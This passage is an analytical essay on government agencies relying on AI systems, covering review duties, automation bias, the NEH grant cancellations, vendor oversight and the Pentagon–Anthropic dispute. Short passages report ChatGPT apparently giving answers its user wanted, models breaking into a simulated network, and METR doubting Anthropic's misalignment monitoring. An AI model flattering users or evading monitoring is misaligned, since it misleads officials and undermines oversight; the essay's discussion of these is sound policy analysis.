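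OMB's rules on high-impact AI also rely largely on the agency. The independent reviewer of an impact assessment works for the same agency, as does the chief AI officer who can grant a waiver. The agency must report waivers to OMB within 30 days. It must also publish summaries of its waivers and of any decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Outsiders can use these disclosures to find some questionable systems, but a one-paragraph summary is unlikely to show whether officials really study the output.

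Hiring has a stronger outside check, because OPM oversees agencies that examine applicants under its authority and plans to cover their use of AI in that oversight. Its staff could check how often officials' recorded reasons match the AI's word for word. But OPM is also urging agencies to adopt AI quickly and supplying some of the software, so it will partly be judging the results of its own policy.

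### Changing the rules

Neither of the main published remedies would extend the ban. Mulligan and Bamberger call for policymaking procedures, and Goodwin and Salem call for negotiated contracts. The FAR Council's June 2026 proposal would change the ban only in its location and wording.

A modest amendment could require the written determination for any purchase of an AI product or service that an agency expects to use in a reserved decision. The official making the determination already has to consider how far a contractor's "work products" would restrict officials' discretion, and an AI system's output could reasonably count as a work product. The agency could repeat the determination when it put the system to a new use or the vendor added an important feature. OMB's "principal basis" test would help to exclude word processors and spreadsheets.

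This would force someone to ask the question before the agency became dependent on the system. But the Federation of American Scientists has found that agencies and vendors already struggle to fit AI guidance together with the FAR, especially in working out when to assess risks. Another signed form could add to the confusion. And if the ban applied only to systems that agencies buy, an agency could avoid it by building an inferior system of its own.

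The direction of the overhaul makes such an addition unlikely. When OMB (2026) announced the proposed rules, its procurement chief, Kevin Rhodes, said that federal purchasing should not be measured by "how well people navigate paperwork". Schwabe reports that under the proposal, any section of the FAR that no statute requires would expire after four years unless the council renewed it. If the council decided that no statute requires the written determination, supporters of the ban would have to defend the determination before they could extend it to AI.

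## When an official adopts an AI system's conclusion

An agency that lawfully buys an AI system can still break the law when it uses the system. Whether or not the ban on contracting out reserved functions covers the purchase, other legal rules govern how officials use the output and often require them to exercise "independent judgment".

In law, the phrase means that an official must reach the conclusion herself, and her reasons must connect to the facts of the case. She may rely on other people's analysis and agree with all of it.

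### The duty to give reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". The Supreme Court explained this test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after regulators dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The regulators doubted drivers would leave the automatic belts attached, but had not properly considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The agency may not ignore an important part of the problem or rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider.

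Judges apply this test to the reasons the agency had when it acted, so government lawyers cannot defend a decision with better reasons they think of later. The reasons must also be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it appeared contrived.

Section 15.308 of the FAR sets a more specific rule for the official who selects the winner of a negotiated contract. The official may use other people's reports, but the decision must represent the official's independent judgment, and the file must contain the reasons for any trade-offs. Suppose one bidder offers better engineers and another charges $2 million less. An evaluation team can describe both bids, but the official must decide whether the better engineers are worth the extra $2 million and record the reasons.

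The procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in *Abdicated Judgment* that courts applying the rule do not expect the official to repeat the evaluators' analysis, but they object when an official merely "parrots back" the strengths and weaknesses of each bid without comparing them. ONR has a similar rule for safety cases that contractors write.

### The fifty-page evaluation

Tillipman imagines a selecting official who is short of staff and close to a deadline. An AI assistant has processed the bids, rated them, written the narrative and recommended a winner. The official reads the assistant's fifty-page report, finds no apparent errors and adopts it as the agency's evaluation and decision. A losing bidder then challenges the award in the Court of Federal Claims, which applies the same test as in *State Farm*.

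The official can repeat the ratings but, Tillipman argues, may be unable to show how the tool weighed quality against price. The vendor controls the tool's design and training data, and its licence may keep both secret. The official could have avoided the problem by writing her own comparison of the bids, but she had no time.

Procurement law rewards thorough files, and an AI system can easily produce tables, ratings and pages of narrative. Tillipman's central argument is that a fuller record may therefore contain less judgment. When people wrote every evaluation, a long one at least suggested that somebody had spent days on the bids.

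She is more persuasive about the loss of judgment than about the risk of losing in court, because courts are more likely to catch an official who adopts a bad report than one who adopts a good report without thinking. Suppose the fifty pages explain, with references to the bids, why the better engineers are worth $2 million. A judge could find a rational connection in the report and have no way of knowing that the official spent twenty minutes on it. The award might well survive unless the losing bidder discovers how the agency used the tool.

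Tillipman does not want to ban such tools, but she sets four conditions for them:

1. The tool presents its reasons in a form that people can read.
2. Its output follows the criteria that the agency announced to bidders.
3. It links each conclusion to the content of the bids.
4. Evaluators can question, revise, add to or reject the output, and their changes reflect independent judgment rather than "cosmetic editing".

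A language model can easily produce clear reasons, arranged by criterion, with page references. That makes its output easier to check, but also easier to adopt without checking. The condition that the official can question and reject the output therefore matters most, and meeting it depends on the official's time and knowledge as much as on the tool.

### Are human evaluators any different?

Selecting officials have always adopted other people's work, but Tillipman argues that AI is different because an official can ask a human evaluator to explain a rating, clear up an ambiguity or reconsider. With a proprietary system, the agency may have neither the legal right nor the technical ability to find out how the system weighed a bid.

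This objection is strong against a program that returns only a score, but weaker against a language model, which will answer as many questions as the official asks. It is hard to know, though, whether its answers are accurate. Arvind Salem points out in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* that the reason a model gives may not be the reason behind its output. But people also give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. Salem accepts that courts cannot see into officials' minds either, and that they check agencies' procedures instead.

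He still thinks courts should be less forgiving of AI. He argues that human imperfection is unavoidable in government, whereas AI is optional. Agency staff also swear an oath, have legal protection if they report wrongdoing, and work under transparency laws. AI being optional is a weak argument unless people would do the same work better. Whistleblower protection seems more important. A former manager exposed the skipped reviews at USIS, but an evaluation tool would not normally report that officials had stopped reading its output.

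Another advantage of a panel of evaluators is that five people who read a bid separately will probably make different mistakes, and their disagreements show the official what to check. If she runs one model five times, it may make the same mistake each time, and other agencies that use the model may make that mistake too.

In both cases, though, the official needs to be able to check the conclusion against the bids. If she signs a panel's report without reading it, she exercises no more judgment than if she signed a model's report unread.

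### The cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history and literature, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, writers and researchers sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled in their favour. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the government chose which grants to cancel.

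The president had ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). The endowment's staff rated its grants for their connection to DEI. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the initiative that also used SweetREX, then took over the review. Neither had experience running grant programmes or judging work in the humanities.

One of them, Justin Fox, turned to grants that the staff had marked as unconnected to DEI. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and be shorter than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications.

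ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition and for a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws. It flagged a project about Chinese American veterans but not one for veterans in West Texas. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have given the answers Fox seemed to want.

Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel. The endowment's acting head, Michael McDonald, did not know ChatGPT had written them. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but conceded that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, and DOGE sent the cancellation letters under his name, which McMahon called a "fig leaf".

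Ascher (2026) writes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's output as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. The ruling supports a smaller figure. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled because of a DEI label. DOGE cancelled others simply because the Biden administration had awarded them.

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. McMahon compared this argument to a lawyer who files invented citations and says, "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT." She said that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. The government could not identify a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. She held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications, they become the government's own for constitutional purposes,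 and it cannot treat them as the work of an "independent, intervening actor".

### What the ruling decided

McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, because DOGE had penalised particular viewpoints and a perceived association with the previous administration. She held that they also violated the guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. She also held that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants, because Congress had given power over them to the endowment's head. She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately.

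None of this means an official breaks the law merely by adopting an AI system's conclusion. DOGE would have had no more authority if its staff had read every application. If McDonald had run the same prompt himself and studied every answer, the constitutional violations would probably have remained. The case did not involve a contract award or the ban on contracting out reserved functions.

Some of the plaintiffs also claimed that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. That claim could have led to a ruling on whether officials who adopt unexamined AI output meet the *State Farm* standard. McMahon did not decide it, because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds and recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear it.

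The ruling therefore prevents an agency from escaping responsibility for a decision by attributing it to software. It does less to require review, because an agency can still accept full responsibility for output that nobody has read.

The plaintiffs also struggled to learn how DOGE had used ChatGPT. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record. They amounted to little more than letters bearing the name of the right official, and none mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon, citing *State Farm*, found that this record did not explain how anyone had chosen the grants, and ordered the government to supplement it. The plaintiffs learned the method only from the about 3,700 further documents and sworn testimony that followed.

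The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that the government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026. The case was still open in late August. The government had disputed McMahon's jurisdiction, so the appeals court could overturn her decision without addressing AI.

Ascher concludes that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the results. That is sensible, but checking would have been easy at the endowment. Reading 1,057 short descriptions at two minutes each would take about 35 hours. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE wanted to act quickly so that government employees could not stall. He and Fox, like the team that signed off the Nimrod safety case, did not properly examine the material they had.

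### Experiments on automation bias

Fox and Cavanaugh were looking for grants to cancel, so their conduct is weak evidence of how officials behave when they are trying to get the answer right. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's output, are better evidence.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice that half the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, and the others scored 85 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

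*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), an earlier experiment, found a larger effect. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent, so experience protected them only partly.

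Both experiments compared wrong advice with right advice, so each gap combines how much the right advice helped with how much the wrong advice misled.

Evidence from civil servants is less alarming. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow it when it was attributed to the algorithm. The civil servants may have been wary because they were surveyed soon after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, but the earlier experiments gave the same result. This weakens the idea that officials defer to software more than they would to a colleague.

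People can also make too little use of good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial with 50 American doctors. All had their usual reference sources, and some were randomly given access to GPT-4 as well, which was already an ageing model. Those with access scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had carefully written the prompt it used when working alone, so some doctors may have asked poor questions rather than ignored good answers.

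Ignoring advice is not always a mistake, however. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied judges in Virginia who received scores predicting whether offenders would commit further crimes. The judges were often lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, which reduced the tool's effect on reoffending. But the judges still had to decide how much the predicted risk should count, and a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence even if he is more likely to reoffend.

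None of these studies tested officials choosing between bids, but they suggest that a warning or a short course is not enough to make a reviewer reliable, and that an agency should measure how its own staff use the advice.

### A worked example of caseload and missed errors

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on her workload as well as her skill. In this invented example, an AI system drafts decisions on benefit claims, and 4 percent of the drafts are wrong. An official has 150 hours a month to review them. Her catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that she notices and corrects, and the example assumes that it falls as she works faster. The calculation is:

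Errors that pass = number of drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

| Drafts a month | Minutes for each | Wrong drafts | Catch rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 12 | 75% | 3 |
| 900 | 10 | 36 | 50% | 18 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 120 | 10% | 108 |

When the caseload rises tenfold, the official misses 36 times as many errors, because there are ten times as many to find and a tenth of the time to spend on each draft.

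Suppose a better model cuts the error rate to 1 percent. If the official reviews 3,000 drafts and catches 10 percent of the errors, 27 errors pass. That is 0.9 percent of all decisions, slightly below the 1 percent that pass when the official spends half an hour on each draft from the weaker model. If the agency's only aim were to avoid errors, it could reasonably choose the better model and the hasty review.

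But the official would contribute very little to most of the decisions. Where the law reserves discretion to her, a low error rate does not show that she has exercised it. Some decisions, such as whether a farmer's excuse for missing a deadline was good enough, also have no agreed right answer, so an error rate can't be calculated for them.

How often reviewers catch errors also depends on the kind of error. Salem describes an algorithm in Arkansas that reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". A reviewer who opened the file would probably have noticed the mistake. If a summary leaves out the farmer's letter about the flood, nothing in the summary looks wrong, so the reviewer will find the error only by reading the original application.

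### Signs of real review

An agency can only infer whether an official exercised judgment, and the best evidence is probably a provisional decision, with reasons, that she records before she sees the AI system's output. This record shows that she can reach a conclusion unaided, and lets the agency see when the output changed her mind. Writing it takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save, so an agency could ask for it only in a random sample of cases, although officials may take more care when they know a case is in the sample.

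In other cases, the agency can check whether the official's reasons mention relevant facts that are in the file but not in the output. It can also ask her to explain a decision without the output in front of her. McDonald could not have passed such a test, because in his testimony he could not say why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others on similar subjects.

The agency can measure the catch rate more directly by planting drafts with known mistakes in the official's queue, counting how many she corrects, and removing the rest before they affect anyone. The experiments with doctors used much the same method.

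Records of how long officials spend on each case can show that review did not happen, since nobody can read sixty long reports in an hour. But a long recorded time doesn't prove that an official reviewed the case, because they may have left the report open without reading it.

Officials can also face obstacles when they disagree with an AI system's conclusion. DOGE overruled McDonald, and housing department staff had to justify disagreeing with SweetREX. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes an hour, a busy official has a strong reason to agree. An agency could remove that incentive by requiring officials to give reasons whether they agree or disagree.

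The easiest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that officials change or reject. A rate of zero across a thousand difficult cases should worry any manager. Other rates are hard to interpret on their own. A rate of 1 percent could mean that officials catch every mistake made by a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time, or only a quarter of the mistakes made by a system that is wrong 4 percent of the time.

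A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because it may reflect careful officials, a poor system or unjustified distrust of a good one. If managers set a target for overrides, officials can meet it by rewording drafts they have not properly examined. To interpret the rate, an agency needs a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong. It could get one by asking experienced staff to decide a sample of cases without seeing the system's answers.

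## What an agency would need to oversee an AI vendor

To buy an AI system well, an agency needs the same experienced staff who can measure its errors. Suppose an agency that pays a disability benefit receives 100,000 claims a year. A vendor offers a hosted model that reads each application and its medical evidence, then recommends an award or a refusal. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a comparable system, Automated Decision Support, which helps to assess veterans' claims.

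The table applies the five abilities that ONR expects of a nuclear licensee to this purchase.

| Ability | What staff must know | What they test | What the contract must grant | When the vendor updates the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See that work is needed | Why claims are slow or wrong now | A sample of existing decisions | Notice before the vendor adds AI features | Ask whether the new version solves a problem the agency has |
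| Specify it | The benefit rules and the evidence claimants send | The draft instructions, on awkward past claims | Control of the criteria and instructions | Check that the same instructions still give the same results |
| Set standards | How often the agency's own assessors err | Wrong awards and wrong refusals, separately | Error limits, with a remedy if the system exceeds them | Apply the limits to each group of claimants again |
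| Supervise | How live claims differ from test claims | Random live cases and appeal results | Records of each output and the version that produced it | Get advance notice and the right to delay |
| Accept | What the system gets wrong, and why | Claims the vendor has never seen | The right to reject the system | Repeat the test while the old version keeps running |

The vendor will probably demonstrate how fast its model reads a hundred-page medical file. Staff who know the claims process may point out that most claims are late because doctors take two months to answer letters, and a faster model would not shorten that wait.

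If the agency does need the system, its staff have to turn the benefit rules into instructions. Suppose the law supports people who cannot reliably walk 50 metres, and a claimant with multiple sclerosis can walk that far on some days but not others. If the agency gives no instruction about conditions that vary like this, the system will still treat her claim one way or the other, and nobody at the agency will have chosen which.

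The agency should set separate limits for wrong awards and wrong refusals rather than a single accuracy standard. A wrong award costs public money, while a wrong refusal may leave a disabled person without an income. The agency also has to measure its own assessors' error rate. Otherwise it might reject a system that errs on 4 percent of claims without realising that its staff err on 6 percent.

### Testing the system and its updates

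For the acceptance test, two experienced assessors separately decide past claims without seeing the system's recommendations. The agency collects 2,000 claims on which they agree and compares the system's answers with theirs. It uses the claims on which they disagree to check whether the system refers hard cases to a person. The vendor must not see any of these claims, because it could train the model to do well on them.

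Suppose the system gets 80 of the 2,000 claims wrong, or 4 percent, and the agency accepts it. A year later the vendor offers a new version that gets only 60 wrong. Since each claim has only two possible outcomes, staff can find every change by checking the claims on which the two versions differ. There are 80 of these, made up of 50 old errors that the new version corrects and 30 new errors that it makes.

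The assessors read the 80 claims and notice that 24 of the new errors concern people whose conditions come and go. Of the 200 such people in the test, the old version got eight wrong and the new one gets 32 wrong, so the error rate for this group has risen from 4 to 16 percent while the overall rate has fallen. A test of only 200 claims would have included about 20 from this group, and the errors among them would have risen from about one to about three, which could easily be chance.

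The agency can do this only if the vendor lets it keep the old version during the test. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes such an arrangement at the Pentagon, which used Anthropic's model Claude. Once the Pentagon had deployed a version, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. Each new version was a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before approving it for use.

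An AI system's results can change even if its version stays the same. If the law changes, or claimants start using AI to write their applications, a system that did well on last year's claims may do worse on this year's. The agency therefore needs new test claims every year.

### How agencies measure up

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) describes in detail how federal agencies buy AI. The auditors studied 13 purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. They examined 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved, as well as officials at the Department of Commerce. GAO chose the purchases for their variety, so the findings don't show how common each problem is.

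Officials at all five agencies said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. The team behind Automated Decision Support struggled to write criteria for comparing vendors because it lacked technical expertise. The White House tells agencies in its purchasing memo to bring the relevant experts together, but an agency without data scientists cannot add one to the team.

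Vendors initiated some AI purchases. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the seller added a chatbot the agency had not asked for. GAO accepts that agencies can get new capabilities faster this way, but warns that they risk unexpected costs and declining reliability if their contracts lack terms for AI. A maintenance chatbot probably does little harm. But if the seller of a benefits agency's records system added a feature that recommended refusing claims, the agency would have acquired it without using the first three abilities in the table.

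Maven, a military system that analyses images to identify possible targets, shows why an agency needs to specify what it is buying. The Department of Defense wanted the system quickly and at first funded it without well-defined requirements. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They have since added performance measures and given several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger contracts.

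Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI tool for disaster planning through an existing contract, because a new one would have taken too long. The existing contract did not let them require further testing from the vendor after the award. Officials working on another tool, which assessed storm damage from aerial images, noticed that it confused different types of home. They told the vendor but did not record the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract. The agency had retired both tools by February 2026.

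None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO studied required staff to record what they learned from buying AI. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers because it judged that the improvement did not justify the cost. An intelligent customer should make that kind of judgment, but officials kept no record of the lessons for the department's other suicide prevention projects. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting such lessons, which should help future buyers ask better questions if they have enough expertise to apply them.

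Some officials already bargain well. A vendor proposed to charge the Army about $300,000 a year per vehicle for targeting software, a total of more than $500 million a year, and the Army refused. But performance is harder to judge than price. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet, because the systems vary so much.

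Cities start with fewer experts. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves. A buyer may not need that ability, but the employees also said they knew much less than vendors about the products, had little leverage to demand more, and were unsure who should monitor a system after the purchase.

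Johnson and colleagues also found that cities typically review purchases only above a certain price, so staff could acquire free or cheap AI tools without the usual checks. Price is a poor guide to the harm a tool can do, since a free chatbot could help decide a child welfare case. The researchers found participants through personal contacts and ended up with mostly large cities, so smaller places with fewer specialists may be worse off.

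### British guidance on AI

British departments have guidance that resembles the intelligent customer rule. The ten principles in the Government Digital Service's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) include having the skills and expertise needed to implement and use AI, involving commercial colleagues from the start, and keeping meaningful human control at the right stages. But no counterpart to ONR inspects departments to check whether the people they rely on can challenge a vendor.

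ONR regulates AI mainly through its existing rules, which set safety goals rather than prescribe technology. A nuclear licensee that buys an AI system capable of affecting safety should therefore expect the same questions about specification and acceptance as for any other contracted work. In 2024 ONR and the American and Canadian nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators acknowledge that the probability of an AI component failing is hard to calculate, and they advise developers to design the wider system to stay safe if the component fails.

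The benefits agency could borrow that idea by letting the system approve straightforward claims and sending every recommended refusal to an assessor who starts from the original evidence. The system would still approve some claims wrongly, but the agency would no longer depend on it to avoid wrongful refusals, which are more harmful. Assessors would also have fewer cases and more time for each.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

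An agency can lose access to an AI system even if it tests the system well. In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its main AI vendors disagreed over the terms of use, and every federal agency that used the vendor's products had to stop.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had supplied a version of Claude to national security users since March 2025. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He warned that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

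The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave agencies that depended on them, like the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in early March. He relied on two laws, which led to separate court cases.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not be able to limit lawful military operations. Officials pointed to Anthropic's power to change its models, and to an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor was using Claude in an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

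Anthropic replied that it did not believe Claude could reliably carry out autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Its restrictions were contract terms that it could not enforce by technical means, and it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said before the designation that the company had no objection to the operation. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

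The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A buyer's own engineers can test whether a model is reliable enough for a task, and an intelligent customer would take a manufacturer's warning seriously before deciding for itself. But whether a democratic government should carry out a lawful kind of surveillance is a political question. A vendor that refuses because it objects to the surveillance is limiting a public decision, though it is also exercising a seller's ordinary freedom to decline business.

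On 27 August the California court set aside the designation made under the narrower of the two laws, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. It held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had acted without a fair process. It accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

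On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts, and warned that any replacement vendor would also have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same label.

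Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent's (2026) *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* reports that seventeen former officials supported the request. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing.

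Whoever is right about the law, the Pentagon's phase-out of Anthropic's models shows how long it can take to replace a supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still moving classified work off the models on 11 September, two weeks after the six-month phase-out period had ended. By early October it had stopped using them and moved Maven to other models, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre. The Pentagon has far more money and technical staff than most agencies, and other vendors wanted its business.

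Many civilian agencies had only days. On 2 March, after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". ONR expects a licensee to do that before signing the contract. The benefits agency could prepare by running its test claims through a second vendor's model every year and keeping its instructions and records in a form another system can use. It would then know roughly how many more errors to expect if it had to switch.

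A second vendor would not help much if the agency had no one who could judge its product. The agency would have to accept a replacement when its staff had the least time to test it.

### Checking a system that outperforms its reviewers

ONR's rule partly answers the objection that this testing is pointless because AI systems will soon assess claims better than the people who check them, if they do not already. Under the rule, a licensee's staff need only be able to challenge an analysis, not produce it themselves. Similarly, an assessor who could not have spotted a rare disease in a scan can still see that the scan belongs to another patient.

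The objection applies more strongly to having a person correct each case. Suppose assessors change 60 of the system's recommendations in a month, and an independent panel later finds that 25 of the changes were right and 35 were wrong. The assessors have added a net ten errors. Unless the law reserves these decisions to them, the agency would do better to spend their time on testing, unusual claims and the wording of the instructions.

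But the panel may also be worse than the system, and the agency would then count some of the system's correct answers as errors. It can reduce this problem by letting the panel see the system's reasons after recording its own decision, and by using facts that emerge later, such as a medical examination a year after the claim. If no such facts emerge and no expert can follow the system's reasoning, the agency cannot check the answer and has to trust the vendor. That is a good reason not to use the system for refusals of that kind.

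Even an AI system that outperforms agency staff would leave policy choices open, such as how much proof to demand from a claimant. Staff can still notice that someone has to make those choices.

### Keeping assessors in practice

These safeguards depend on people who know how to assess a claim, and they may lose that skill once the system does most of the assessing. The inspectors who audited British Energy asked when the company had last done a contractor's job itself. The benefits agency could always give a recent date if its assessors decided a random tenth of its claims, 10,000 a year, without AI.

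If an assessor can decide 500 claims a year, the agency needs the equivalent of 20 full-time assessors to decide 10,000. It could use a permanent team of 20, or share the work among 100 assessors who each spend a fifth of their time on it and the rest on reviewing the system. The second arrangement takes the same number of hours but is much safer, because if the vendor withdrew the system, the 100 practised assessors could decide claims full-time and get through 50,000 a year, compared with 10,000 for the team of 20.

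Half the claims would still have to wait, so the agency would need to decide in advance which claimants came first. The agency would also use the reserved claims to train new staff and to supply the fresh test claims it needs every year.

If the system is more accurate than the assessors, the claimants whose cases go to people will suffer more errors, and they will probably wait longer. The agency could reduce the harm by letting the system examine each reserved claim after the assessor has recorded a decision, then having a second person look at any disagreement. The assessors would still get their practice, though the checks would add some work. A finance ministry looking for savings may see only 20 salaries spent on work that software could do, so the reserve probably needs protection in the agency's budget or its rules.

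### Sharing scarce experts

Hundreds of agencies cannot each hire a team of AI specialists, especially after so many people left the US federal workforce in 2025, but they can share some of the work. The General Services Administration runs USAi, a platform that gives other agencies access to several companies' models. According to GAO, it also tests leading models repeatedly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, plans to evaluate the security of commercial models and develop methods that others can use.

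Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Few departments could run such a test, and any department considering giving an AI agent access to its network should want the result. But the test cannot show whether the same model misunderstands the rule about walking 50 metres. A central body does not have the agency's claims, and it would need the agency's assessors to tell it which answers were right.

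Shared evaluators also depend on what vendors let them see. In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It considered Anthropic's risk report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

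METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An agency with only the published report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. This is a strong argument for agencies to share experts who have privileged access, since no vendor would open its confidential records to hundreds of separate customers. It is also a reason not to rely on those experts too heavily. Even METR, with its specialists and access, could not be confident, so a certificate from a central body would not prove that a model was safe.

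METR was also assessing catastrophic risk, which is not what a benefits agency would ask about. A model could pose no such risk and still refuse benefits to too many people with multiple sclerosis.

ONR lets a licensee use its parent company's experts if the licensee can judge their work. Agencies could similarly rely on a central AI body, which could test models for security, negotiate access with vendors and lend specialists to agencies before a large purchase. The benefits agency would keep its own assessors and at least a few people who could design a test, read the central body's findings and recognise when they did not cover the agency's claimants.

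A small agency might manage with one or two such people if its system only sorts letters. An agency whose system recommends refusing benefits would need more, and should probably delay the purchase if it cannot find them.
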